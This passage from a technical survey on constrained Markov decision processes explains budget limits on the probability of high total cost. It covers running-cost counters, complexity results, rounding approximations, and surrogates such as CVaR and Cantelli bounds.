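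The recursion fails at step 2. With a penalty of 5, an agent that has incurred no cost can earn 11 there, and an agent that has already incurred a cost of 1 can earn $11-5=6$. The model has only one state at step 2, so $V_2$ would need two values for it.

In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues face the same problem when they count only the cost of safe runs. They add a penalty for failure and try to move every term that depends on the end of the run into the value of the last state, but that value depends on the history. Storing the history is impractical for all but the smallest problems, since even a model with 10 states and 5 actions has about 20 quadrillion possible histories by the tenth step. Storing the running total and the flag is enough, because the final value depends on nothing else in the history.

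A few functions of the total cost do allow a recursion on the original states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) mention the exponential as one example in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each step, so a modified recursion can multiply where the usual one adds.

The overspending indicator is generally not such a product. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and takes three steps, at each of which it can go fast and spend 1 unit or go carefully and spend nothing. Any run with two or more fast steps overspends. If the indicator were a product, the factor for every choice at every step would be nonzero, because each choice occurs in some run that overspends. The product for a run with three careful steps would then be nonzero, but the indicator is zero for that run because it spends nothing.

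### Why the agent needs to remember past cost

In the two-step example, a Markov policy earns as much as any policy within the limit because the agent controls its spending completely and can plan all of it in advance. When costs are partly random, the agent may do better by reacting to them.

Xu and Mannor give an example with two steps and a target of at least 0 for the total reward. At step 1 the agent has no choice and receives $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. At step 2 it can choose action $a$, which gives 0, or action $b$, which gives $+1$ or $-2$ with equal probability. The outcome of step 1 doesn't change the state, so a Markov policy has to choose $a$ and $b$ with the same probabilities after either outcome.

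| Choice at step 2 | Success after $+1$ | Success after $-1$ | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ after $+1$, $b$ after $-1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $b$ after $+1$, $a$ after $-1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent that is ahead should keep what it has, and one that is behind should gamble, because a loss of 1 and a loss of 3 both miss the target. This policy raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.75. Tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$ gives 0.5 whatever the coin's bias, and so does a lottery over Markov policies. Lotteries make the set of achievable pairs convex, but they don't give the agent information about the run so far.

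The last two rows of the table have the same occupancy measure as a fair coin toss at step 2, since each takes $a$ in half of the runs. All three have an average total reward of $-0.25$, but the success probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 for the two rows and 0.5 for the coin toss. These differences come from how the agent responds to luck, whereas those in the running example came from how it coordinated its own choices.

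If the owner required success in at least 60% of runs, a search over Markov policies would find no suitable policy, although a non-Markov one exists. Treating the reward as a negative cost turns this requirement into a total-cost limit with a threshold of 0 and an accepted failure probability of 0.4.

Objectives other than limits on a probability can also require memory. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, consider an agent that minimises the average of some increasing function of its total cost. They note that the agent needs to know the cost accumulated so far to choose well, even if it observes the state perfectly. A straight-line function is an exception, because minimising its average also minimises the average total cost.

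### Comparison with a limit on the variance

A designer who worries about bad runs might limit the variance of the total cost instead. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathbb{E}[D^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[D]\big)^2,$$

and it also depends on more than the occupancy measure. The three coin-tossing policies all spend 1 unit on average, but the variance of their spending is 0.5, 1 and 0, in the order of the table.

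Memory matters here as well. In an example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent can stop with nothing or continue. If it continues, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the variance of the total reward must be zero. An agent that remembers its first reward can always bring the total to 1. A Markov policy can't base the second choice on the first reward, so it has to stop and earns nothing.

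A lottery over two policies that meet a limit on the variance of total cost can break that limit, which never happens with a limit on the probability of a high total cost. Suppose an agent has one step and can choose a cost of 0 or 2. Both choices have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 1. This happens because the formula for variance subtracts the square of the average cost. The agent can reach an average of 0 or 2 with no variance, but not an average of 1, so the set of achievable averages and variances isn't convex, even over all randomised history-dependent policies.

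Mannor and Tsitsiklis work instead with the average and the average square, $\mathbb{E}[D]$ and $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$. Both are weighted averages under a lottery, so the achievable pairs form a convex set with flat sides. But a limit on the variance is a curved condition on these pairs, because the variance includes the square of $\mathbb{E}[D]$. Even after adding the running total to the state, they found an exact method only for a variance of zero and offered an approximate one for other limits. The overspending probability has no such squared term, so adding the running total is enough to make the owner's budget constraint linear again.

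## Solving the total-cost problem exactly, and how hard that is

Once the state includes the running total, step 2 of the example has two possible states, one where the agent has already spent a unit and one where it hasn't. The probability of going fast at both steps is then a variable in the linear program, and the owner's budget limit caps that variable. Xu and Mannor use this construction for targets on total reward, and it works the same way for costs.

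### The linear program on pairs

Pair each state $s$ with a number $w$, the cost accumulated before the current step. Suppose for now that all costs and the threshold $C$ are non-negative whole numbers. A run that has passed $C$ can then never come back under it, so there is no need to record how far over it is. The running total starts at 0 and changes by the rule

$$w_{t+1}=\min\big(w_t+c_t(s_t,a_t),\;C+1\big),$$

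where the value $C+1$ stands for "over". The next pair depends only on the current pair and action, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP. If $x_t(s,w,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ with running total $w$ and taking action $a$, the flow-balance equations are

$$\sum_a x_{t+1}(s',w',a)=\sum_{\substack{(s,w,a):\\ \min(w+c_t(s,a),\,C+1)=w'}}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,w,a).$$

The total-cost limit charges 1 at the end of every run that is over the threshold:

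$$\sum_{(s,w,a):\;w+c_T(s,a)>C}x_T(s,w,a)\le\alpha .$$

The objective sums $r_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,w,a)$ over all pairs and actions. Applying the division from the first section to each pair separately gives the policy. To run it, the agent keeps a counter, looks up the action for its current state and counter value, and then adds the cost it has just incurred to the counter. If an action's cost is random, the transition probabilities of the pairs include the cost probabilities, and the agent must be able to observe the cost it incurred.

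In the larger model, the limit is an expected-cost constraint, so the agent gains nothing by remembering more than the current step, the state and the running total.

In the example, the agent has spent nothing before step 1, and 0 or 1 before step 2. The optimal solution has $x_1(\text{fast})=0.1$ and these values at step 2:

| Spent before step 2 | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
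| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the entry for going fast after spending 1, $x_2(1,\text{fast})$, counts toward the limit of 0.1, so the agent always goes fast at step 2 if it has spent nothing. A run that goes fast at step 1 gains 5 but loses the 11 at step 2 unless it also goes fast there, so the average reward is $11-6\,x_1(\text{fast})+11\,x_2(1,\text{fast})$. Within the limit, this is largest when both unknowns are 0.1, which gives 11.5. The resulting policy goes fast with probability 0.1 at step 1 and always at step 2, and its average reward equals that of the best lottery in the previous section.

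The action is the same in both rows of the table, so the agent can run this policy without a counter, although the linear program needed both rows to find it. In Xu and Mannor's gamble from the previous section, the agent also needs the counter while running the policy.

Dynamic programming also works again, because the values 11 and 6 at step 2 under a price of 5 now belong to separate pairs. At step 1, going fast is worth $5+6$ and going carefully is worth $0+11$, so they tie, and the limit sets the probabilities of choosing them to 0.1 and 0.9.

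The owner can impose both limits at once by adding the accident flag to the pairs. If the run continues after an accident, the best policy under both limits earns 8.6, compared with 8.85 under the accident limit alone. This policy makes two random choices, as many as there are limits. It goes fast at step 1 with probability $7/12$. At step 2 it always goes fast if it has spent nothing or has had an accident, and otherwise goes fast with probability about 0.08.

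### A reach-avoid limit is a budget of zero

The counter takes $C+2$ values, the whole numbers from 0 to $C$ and "over". When $C=0$, the only values are 0 and "over". If every move into the unsafe set costs 1 and every other move costs 0, a run is over a budget of zero exactly when it has entered the unsafe set, so the counter is the flag from the section on the reach-avoid program.

The translation also works in the other direction. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) turns a total-cost limit into a limit on entering risky states by marking as risky every pair whose running total is above the budget. The two constraints are the same on the pairs and differ only in the number of counter values. A limit on the probability of more than three scrapes to a bumper falls in between, with $C=3$ and five counter values.

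The table shows the effect on the first section's problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps.

| Limit on the probability of | Counter values | Pairs | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the unsafe set | 2 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| More than 3 scrapes | 5 | 5,000 | 2.5 million |
| Spending more than 200 euros, counted in euros | 202 | 202,000 | 101 million |
| Spending more than 200 euros, counted in cents | 20,002 | 20 million | 10 billion |

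If every cost is a multiple of 5 euros, the designer can shrink the larger problems by counting in units of 5 euros, and 42 values are enough. The agent also can't reach many of the pairs. For example, if no step costs more than 4 euros, the total after three steps is at most 12 euros. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build the list of pairs forwards from the start of the run and include only those the agent can reach.

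A designer can also avoid the large linear program by searching for the price of overspending, as in the section on getting a policy. Testing each price takes one backward pass over the pairs. For the 200-euro budget, a pass takes about a billion multiplications if each action has ten possible next states, far less work than solving a linear program with 101 million unknowns.

### Why the size of the numbers matters

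The method takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows with the size of the numbers and not with the number of digits. For example, changing the unit from euros to cents adds two digits to the threshold but makes the program a hundred times larger. The reach-avoid program does not have this problem, because its flag has two or three values whatever the rewards and probabilities are.

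A faster exact method is unlikely to exist, because a total-cost limit can express the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In that problem, one chooses which items to pack, each with a weight and a value, to maximize their total value without exceeding the bag's weight capacity.

McMahan and Zhu express the knapsack problem in a model with one state and two actions. At step $i$ the agent either leaves item $i$ or takes it, earning its value as reward and adding its weight as cost. The budget is the bag's capacity, which the agent may never exceed. If the owner in the running example lowers the accepted probability of overspending to zero, the example becomes a knapsack problem with two items. They have values 5 and 11 and weigh 1 each, and the capacity is 1, so the best choice is the second item. Nothing in McMahan and Zhu's model is random, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding up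 numbers. When the accepted probability is zero, every policy in a lottery must stay within the budget, so randomising doesn't help, by the averaging argument from the previous section.

Xu and Mannor's reduction instead encodes the item weights $w_i$ in the transition probabilities. The agent moves through states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, one for each item. If it skips item $i$, it earns nothing and moves to the next state with certainty. If it takes the item, it earns the item's value $v_i$ but reaches the next state only with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise it enters a bad state with a penalty so large that no reward can make up for it.

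If the agent takes a set of items with total weight $w$, it avoids the bad state with probability $2^{-w}$, which is at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when $w \le W$. So the agent can reach a total reward of at least $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when some set of items has total value at least $V$ and total weight at most $W$.

Suppose three items have values 6, 5 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and 2, and let $V=9$ and $W=4$. Taking the last two earns 9 with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, exactly the required probability. Taking the first two would earn 11, but with probability $\tfrac1{32}$, which is too low.

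The reduction has a gap. Writing $2^{-w}$ in binary takes about $w$ digits, but writing the weight $w$ takes only about $\log_2 w$. Knapsack problems are hard only when the weights are huge, and the model then takes exponentially long to write down. The conclusion still holds, because McMahan and Zhu's version avoids the problem by putting the weights into the costs.

Xu and Mannor's algorithm is the one described above, with rewards instead of costs. If the rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and there are $T$ steps, the running total lies between $-TK$ and $TK$, so the larger model has about $2TK$ pairs for each state. To maximise the probability of reaching the target, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 at the end of every run that reaches it and solves the larger model by dynamic programming. To maximise the average total while keeping that probability at or above a required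 level, it gives two rewards at the end, the total itself and the 1 for reaching the target, and solves a linear program in which the average of the second must be at least that level.

The first version was tested on a machine that wears out over 20 periods and costs a random amount to replace. For each cost target between 5 and 9, the policy computed for that target met it more often than the other policies compared, including the one with the lowest average cost.

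### Exact complexity results

NP doesn't fully capture how hard the problem is. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability, when costs are non-negative whole numbers and a run is certain to reach a final state whatever the agent does.

Even with a fixed policy, it is hard to decide whether the probability of staying within the budget reaches a given level. Suppose there are 50 steps, each with its own cost, and a fair coin toss decides whether each cost is added to the total. There are $2^{50}$ equally likely combinations, about $10^{15}$, and the probability is the fraction of them whose sum is within the budget. If the costs are small whole numbers, many combinations have the same sum, and a table of running totals is a quick way to count them. But if the costs have many digits,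 almost every combination can have a different sum, so the table can need almost as many entries as there are combinations.

Haase and Kiefer prove that this question is complete for the class PP when the model has no loops. PP is the class of questions that ask whether at least half of the possible outcomes of a series of coin tosses pass some quick test, and it includes all of NP. A model with a fixed last step has no loops once the state includes the step number. For a reach-avoid limit, a single forward pass through the steps gives the exact probability. Simulated runs can estimate the probability for either limit, so the difficulty is in computing it exactly.

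When the agent can choose its actions, the question becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A simple recursion stays within this memory limit. To find the best chance of success from a pair, it tries each action in turn and computes the value of each possible next pair from scratch instead of storing a table of values.

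The proof that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE starts from a game. Two players go through a list of numbers, alternately choosing whether to take the next one, and the first player wins if the numbers taken add up to exactly $T$. Haase and Kiefer replace the second player with coin tosses. An agent that only wants to stay within its budget would never take a number, so they give it a reason to do so. Each time the agent incurs a cost, the run ends immediately with a small probability proportional to that cost, and succeeds if the total is still within the budget. A run that reaches the end of the list always fails. The chance of success is therefore roughly proportional to the total cost, up to the budget, and the best policy tries to reach exactly the budget.

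If the model has loops, the running-total method still takes at most exponential time. Haase and Kiefer prove that no method is essentially faster if the requirement can combine several inequalities, for example to say that the total must equal a given number. This result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions, because some problems in the class EXP are known to need exponential time. They left open whether the problem is that hard for a single budget.

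*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) compares these results with those for other constraints. A problem with a single limit on the probability of reaching a set, or on the probability that the highest cost in a run passes a threshold, can be solved in polynomial time. For the total cost up to a target state, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model but pseudo-polynomial in the size of the thresholds, so a model with many states and a small budget is still manageable.

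| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can some policy meet one reach-avoid limit? | Polynomial time |
| Does a fixed policy stay within the budget often enough (no loops)? | PP-complete |
| The same with loops | In PSPACE |
| Can some policy stay within one budget often enough (no loops)? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with loops | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time |
| Can some policy meet a combination of inequalities on the total (with loops)? | EXP-complete |

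Reach-avoid problems can also become hard with many limits. To visit each of twenty goal sets with its own minimum probability, the agent may have to remember which sets it has already visited, and there are about a million possible combinations. Randour and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, but they give a polynomial-time method for nested sets, where each set contains the next. For twenty nested sets, a flag with 21 values is enough to record the innermost set reached.

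Thresholds on the same total are nested, so one counter can handle several of them. For example, if the total may exceed 100 in at most 10% of runs and 200 in at most 1%, the counter only needs to run up to 200. Limits on two different totals, such as fuel and time, need two counters, and the number of combined values is the product of the number of values each counter can take.

Designers may also want to know the smallest budget that is sufficient with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer find it by trying a budget and halving the remaining range after each answer. The search needs an upper end, and they give a budget that is sufficient with probability $\tau$ under every policy:

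$$k_{\max}\left\lceil n\left(\frac{-\ln(1-\tau)}{p_{\min}^{\,n}}+1\right)\right\rceil ,$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $k_{\max}$ the largest cost of one step and $p_{\min}$ the smallest non-zero probability. With 20 states, a smallest probability of one half, costs of at most 1 and $\tau=0.9$, this is about 48 million. The halving search still needs only 26 trials, although the trials with large budgets are slow.

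### Rounding the costs

Real-valued costs, or whole-number costs with many digits, make the exact method impractical. A designer can instead round every cost to a multiple of some unit $\delta$ and solve the rounded problem exactly. Xu and Mannor round rewards down, which for costs means rounding up. Each step then adds less than $\delta$ to the total, so over $T$ steps the rounded total $\hat D$ exceeds the true total $D$ by less than $T\delta$. For every policy,

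$$\mathbb{P}(D\le C-T\delta)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}(\hat D\le C)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}(D\le C).$$

The policy that maximises the middle probability is therefore at least as likely to keep the total cost within $C$ as any policy is to keep it within $C-T\delta$. With $T=50$ steps, a budget of $C=200$ and a unit of $\delta=0.1$, the gap $T\delta$ is 5 and the counter needs 2,002 values.

This guarantee can be weak, because lowering the budget slightly can greatly reduce the achievable reward. If the owner in the example lowers the budget from 1 to 0.9, a single fast step exceeds it. The agent may then go fast in only a tenth of runs, and its average reward falls from 11.5 to 1.6. Rounding up can have the same effect. With a unit of 0.3, the cost of a fast step rounds up to 1.2, so one fast step exceeds the budget in the rounded problem.

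Alyassi and Khonji avoid this loss by also raising the budget by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. They round each step's cost up to a multiple of $\varepsilon c_{\max}/T$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. This adds at most $\varepsilon c_{\max}$ to a run's total, which is at most $\varepsilon C$ if no step costs more than the budget. Every policy that meets the true limit therefore meets the relaxed one, so the solution earns at least as much as the true optimum. However, its total may exceed $C$ in more than a share $\alpha$ of runs, though it exceeds $(1+\varepsilon)C$ in at most a share $\alpha$. In the example, a unit of 0.3 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.6$ and a relaxed budget of 1.6. One fast step, rounded to 1.2, now fits the budget but two, at 2.4, do not, so the program finds the policy that earns 11.5.

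The rounded total takes at most $T\lceil T/\varepsilon\rceil+1$ values, however many digits the costs have. For 50 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 25,000 values. Those above the relaxed budget can again be merged into one value, "over", which leaves about 2,200 if the budget is four times the largest cost of a step.

Alyassi and Khonji then solve an integer program, because they want a deterministic policy. An integer program requires some unknowns to be whole numbers, and solving one can take exponential time. Their tests used limits on entering risky states, not on total cost. The solver took 126 seconds for a robot that moved 35 steps on a very large grid. The model had 16,206 combinations of step, state and action, while a tree with a separate branch for every history would have had about $5\times10^{36}$ nodes.

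If the agent may randomise, the ordinary linear program on the rounded pairs is enough. It takes polynomial time for a given $\varepsilon$, and it relaxes the budget but not the probability $\alpha$.

McMahan and Zhu round down instead, which also keeps the reward at least as high as the true optimum while letting the total go slightly over the budget. In their tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one with $\varepsilon=0.1$ solved problems with 100 steps in about 2 seconds. A designer who must stay within the budget can divide it by $1+\varepsilon$ before rounding. This reduced the reward only a little in their tests, but the example above shows that it can lose almost all of it.

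Deterministic policies need a different method. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) approximates the best deterministic policy under a limit on average cost or a limit that must hold with certainty. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the result to limits on a probability. The policy it finds earns at least the optimum, but its cost may exceed the relaxed budget $C+\varepsilon$ with probability up to the relaxed limit $\alpha+\varepsilon$.

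The method gives the agent an allowance of risk to divide among the possible next pairs. For example, if the allowance is 0.1 and an action leads to one of two pairs with equal probability, the agent can give 0.1 to each pair, or 0.2 to one and 0 to the other. Finding the best division is itself a kind of knapsack problem, so McMahan rounds the allowances too.

The running time is polynomial, but the bound is enormous. For 10 states, 10 steps, 2 actions, costs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, rounding the totals gives about 10,000 pairs, and the bound is about $10^{34}$ operations, leaving out constant factors. McMahan presents the method as the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. For randomised policies, however, the linear program on Alyassi and Khonji's rounded pairs gives a stronger guarantee with far less computation. McMahan therefore mainly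 adds a method for deterministic policies that also handles several kinds of limits.

It is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any policy meets both the budget and the probability limit exactly. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can always find such a policy, even one with a poor reward, so an efficient method has to relax the constraint.

### Refunds and runs without a fixed end

The label "over" relies on costs never being negative. If a car can refuel or a project can receive a refund, a run that has passed the threshold may come back under it, so the counter has to keep tracking the total. If a run has a fixed number of steps $T$, one can remove negative costs by adding a constant $m$ to every cost and raising the threshold from $C$ to $C+mT$, as Jiang and colleagues note.

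Suppose the costs are $-1$, 0 or 1, the run has 50 steps and the budget is 10. Adding 1 to each cost gives costs of 0, 1 or 2 and a budget of 60, so the counter needs 62 values: 0 to 60 and "over". A run gets the label "over" only when its original total would stay above 10 even with a cost of $-1$ at every remaining step. Runs that end early need extra steps with an original cost of 0 so that every run has 50 steps.

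With refunds, the limit may have to hold at every moment and not just at the end, as it does for the car that can refuel on the way. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint. On the pairs, it is again a reach-avoid limit, with every pair above the budget in the unsafe set.

Refunds also weaken the rounding guarantees. A cost of 1,000,000 followed by a refund of 999,999 leaves a total of 1, but a rounding unit small enough for a budget of 1 gives the counter millions of values. McMahan and Zhu prove that with negative costs, finding a policy that is as good as the optimum and only slightly over the budget is NP-hard. Their methods run in polynomial time only if the largest cost is not too large, either relative to the budget or in absolute terms.

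When a task has no last step, the number of pairs is still finite if costs are non-negative whole numbers, because the counter stops at "over". If the agent can wait forever at no cost, the linear program needs the extra care described in the section on getting a policy. If costs can be both positive and negative, the running total can grow without limit in either direction, so there may be infinitely many pairs. For limits on several such totals, Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

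Discounting causes a different difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, no two sequences of costs have the same total. (If two did, $9/10$ would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all $-1$, 0 or 1, but the denominator of a rational root must divide the leading coefficient.) After 50 steps there are about $10^{15}$ possible totals, and merging equal totals does not help.

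Randour and colleagues link the exact problem for discounted totals to a long-standing problem that nobody knows how to decide. They solve a version in which the algorithm may answer either way when the threshold is within a small margin of the borderline, but even this version is NP-hard for a single limit. In practice, a designer can cut the run off and round. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the costs after step 50 add at most about 0.05 to the total, so the designer can lower the threshold by that amount and treat the task as one with 50 steps.

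## Replacing the total-cost limit with an easier one

The exact method multiplies the number of states by the number of values the counter can take, so designers often replace the limit on the probability of a high total cost with one that is easier to handle. If every policy that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the original limit, the replacement is a conservative surrogate. It usually also excludes some acceptable policies, which can reduce the agent's reward. In the running example, the exact limit allows an average reward of 11.5.

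### Limits on average spending

The simplest surrogate is a cap on average spending, because the linear program for averages doesn't need to track a running total. But a cap at the threshold itself, $\mathbb{E}[D]\le C$, barely limits the probability of overspending. An agent that tosses one coin and then goes either fast twice or careful twice spends 1 unit on average but overspends in half of its runs. With a budget of 100, an agent could spend 101 in 99% of its runs and nothing in the rest, and still meet the cap.

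In the example, the linear program with this cap happens to return the policy that goes carefully and then fast, which earns 11 and never overspends. If going fast earned 8 at either step, the program could equally well return the policy that goes fast with probability one half at each step, which overspends in a quarter of runs.

Markov's inequality shows how low the cap has to be. If total cost is never negative, every run satisfies $C\cdot\mathbf 1[D>C]\le D$, because the left-hand side is 0 unless $D$ exceeds $C$. Taking averages gives $C\,\mathbb{P}(D>C)\le\mathbb{E}[D]$, and therefore

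$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le\alpha C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{P}(D>C)\le\alpha .$$

If costs are whole numbers, a run that overspends costs at least $C+1$, so capping the average cost at $\alpha(C+1)$ keeps the probability of overspending at or below $\alpha$. In the example, the cap is $0.1\times2=0.2$. The agent spends all of this at step 2, where each unit earns 11, so its average reward is 2.2. It never overspends, although the owner would accept overspending in a tenth of runs.

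The inequality is tight only if every run has a total cost of either zero or barely more than the budget. Suppose the budget is 100, the accepted probability is 5%, and a policy has a total cost of exactly 50 in every run. The policy always stays well under the budget, but its average cost is ten times the cap of 5. If negative costs can make the total negative, the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold.

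The loss can also be tiny. Lu and Yi controlled a battery in a standard model of a small power grid, with a 15% limit on the probability that discounted overloads exceed a threshold. The best deterministic policy under that limit had a return of 4.464, and the best lottery under the Markov cap had a return of 4.455, which is 0.2% less.

The low cap caused more trouble when they had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. With up to 10,000 samples for each state and action, they could not confirm that any policy met the cap. With 5,000 samples for each, their method for the original limit found the best policy in all 60 trials.

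### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average total cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is the average over the most expensive tenth. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave an early treatment of limits on CVaR, and on the probability itself, for agents that learn from experience. They use a formula from finance:

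$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D-\eta)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. (They write the level as the share of runs outside the tail, so 0.9 in their notation is 0.1 here.) The best $\eta$ is the value at risk, the smallest level that the total exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs.

The surrogate is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)\le C$. To see why it guarantees the original limit, take an $\eta$ that attains the minimum. It can't be above $C$, because the second term is never negative. If it is below $C$, the surrogate says that $\mathbb{E}[(D-\eta)^+]\le\alpha(C-\eta)$. In every run that overspends, $(D-\eta)^+$ is larger than $C-\eta$, so

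$$(C-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}(D>C)\le\mathbb{E}\big[(D-\eta)^+\big]\le\alpha(C-\eta),$$

and dividing by $C-\eta$ gives the limit. If $\eta=C$, the average excess over $C$ is zero and the agent never overspends. Setting $\eta=0$ gives Markov's cap $\mathbb{E}[D]\le\alpha C$, so a CVaR limit allows every policy that this cap allows.

In the example, limiting the CVaR to at most 1 gives a reward of 11. If the agent spends at least 1 unit in most runs and 2 units in a share $q \le 0.1$ of them, the worst tenth averages $1+10q$. This exceeds the limit unless $q=0$, so the agent goes carefully and then fast.

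The owner can recover most of the missing 0.5 by using a CVaR limit of 1.9. Spending is always a whole number, so it exceeds 1 exactly when it exceeds 1.9. A CVaR limit of 1.9 therefore still guarantees the original limit, and it allows $q=0.09$ and an average reward of 11.45.

With the surrogate, the linear program still needs pairs of a state and a running total, because $(D-\eta)^+$ depends on the whole run, just as the overspending indicator does. It also needs a value for $\eta$. The constraint is linear once $\eta$ is fixed, and if costs are whole numbers, it is enough to solve the program for each whole-number $\eta$ from 0 to $C$ and keep the best result. In the example, $\eta=1$ gives 11, but any value below 1 gives at most 1.1. Chow and colleagues instead adjust $\eta$ during training, along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint.

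CVaR responds more smoothly to small changes in cost than the overspending probability does. Suppose the cost of a fast step rises slightly, to 1.01. The overspending probability of going carefully and then fast jumps from 0 to 1, but its CVaR rises only from 1 to 1.01. This makes CVaR much easier to use in a method that improves a policy by small changes.

CVaR is also subadditive, so the CVaR of a sum is never larger than the sum of the CVaRs. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, point out that value at risk lacks this property. Suppose each of two vans independently has a repair bill of 100 with probability 0.08. Each van has a bill less than 10% of the time, so its value at risk at level 0.1 is 0. The pair has at least one bill with probability about 0.154, so its value at risk is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each van and about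 106 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. An owner can therefore set a CVaR limit for each van and add the limits to get one for the fleet.

A lottery between two policies can break a CVaR limit that both meet, as it can with the variance, but it can't break a limit on the probability of a high total cost that both meet. For example, one policy might always spend 1 unit, while another spends 2 units in 5% of its runs and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1. A fair lottery between them spends 2 units in 2.5% of runs and 1 unit in half of them, so its worst tenth of runs averages 1.25 units.

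CVaR can also be applied to quantities other than the total cost of a run. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) has an example that limits the CVaR of a per-step quantity, such as speed, over the states and actions the agent visits. This limits the worst steps, but the total cost of a run can still be high. In the running example no step costs more than 1, so an agent that always goes fast meets a per-step limit of 1 yet overspends in every run. Chapman and colleagues study the highest cost along a run, such as the peak water level in a storm drain. Their method adds the highest cost so far to the state and searches over a parameter like $\eta$.

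### Limits and penalties on the overshoot

Unlike the original limit, CVaR accounts for the size of the overshoot, so it suits requirements such as the dose limit discussed earlier. Yi and colleagues see this difference as a drawback because a method based on CVaR may be too cautious and doesn't solve the designer's original problem.

One can also limit the average overshoot, with $\mathbb{E}[(D-C)^+]\le\beta$. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint too, although it doesn't limit the average over the worst share of runs. In general it doesn't limit the probability of exceeding $C$, because an agent could exceed it by a tiny amount in every run. With whole-number costs, every overshoot is at least 1, so setting $\beta=\alpha$ guarantees the original limit. In the example, the only possible overshoot is 1, so this limit is equivalent to the original and the agent still earns 11.5.

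Jiang and colleagues also replace the limit with a fixed penalty. A run that exceeds the budget pays $\lambda D$, and any other run pays nothing. Let $R_{\max}$ be the best average reward without a limit and $R_0$ the best among policies that never overspend. After penalties, the best policy earns at least $R_0$, and before penalties it earns at most $R_{\max}$, so its average penalty is at most $R_{\max}-R_0$. Every run that overspends pays more than $\lambda C$. Hence

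$$\mathbb{P}(D>C)\le\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{\lambda C},$$

and a penalty rate of at least $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(\alpha C)$ guarantees the limit. In the example this is $(16-11)/0.1=50$. Any rate above 2.5 already makes going fast twice worse than going fast once, so the formula asks for about twenty times more than necessary. The resulting policy earns 11. The penalty turns the task into an ordinary MDP without constraints, but its state still includes the running total.

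### Limits on the mean and the standard deviation

Another surrogate uses only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality says that, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(D-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

It follows from Markov's inequality. For any $u\ge0$, the event on the left implies $(D-\mu+u)^2\ge(\lambda+u)^2$, whose probability is at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(\lambda+u)^2$. Choosing $u=\sigma^2/\lambda$ gives the result. With $\lambda=C-\mu$, the surrogate becomes

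$$\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma\le C .$$

For $\alpha=0.1$ the square root is 3, so the mean total cost plus three standard deviations must stay within the budget. Going carefully and then fast gives a total cost with mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so it only just qualifies, and the best reward in the example is again 11.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that every policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR limit. They use the stricter condition because it is easier to estimate from trial runs. With $\alpha=0.02$ and 1,000 trial runs, only about 20 runs enter an estimate of CVaR, and about as many enter an estimate of the overspending probability when that is close to 2%. If most runs have some cost, nearly all of them help to estimate the mean and standard deviation. The agent still needs the running total $w_t$, because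 the square of the total cost is a sum of step costs that include it:

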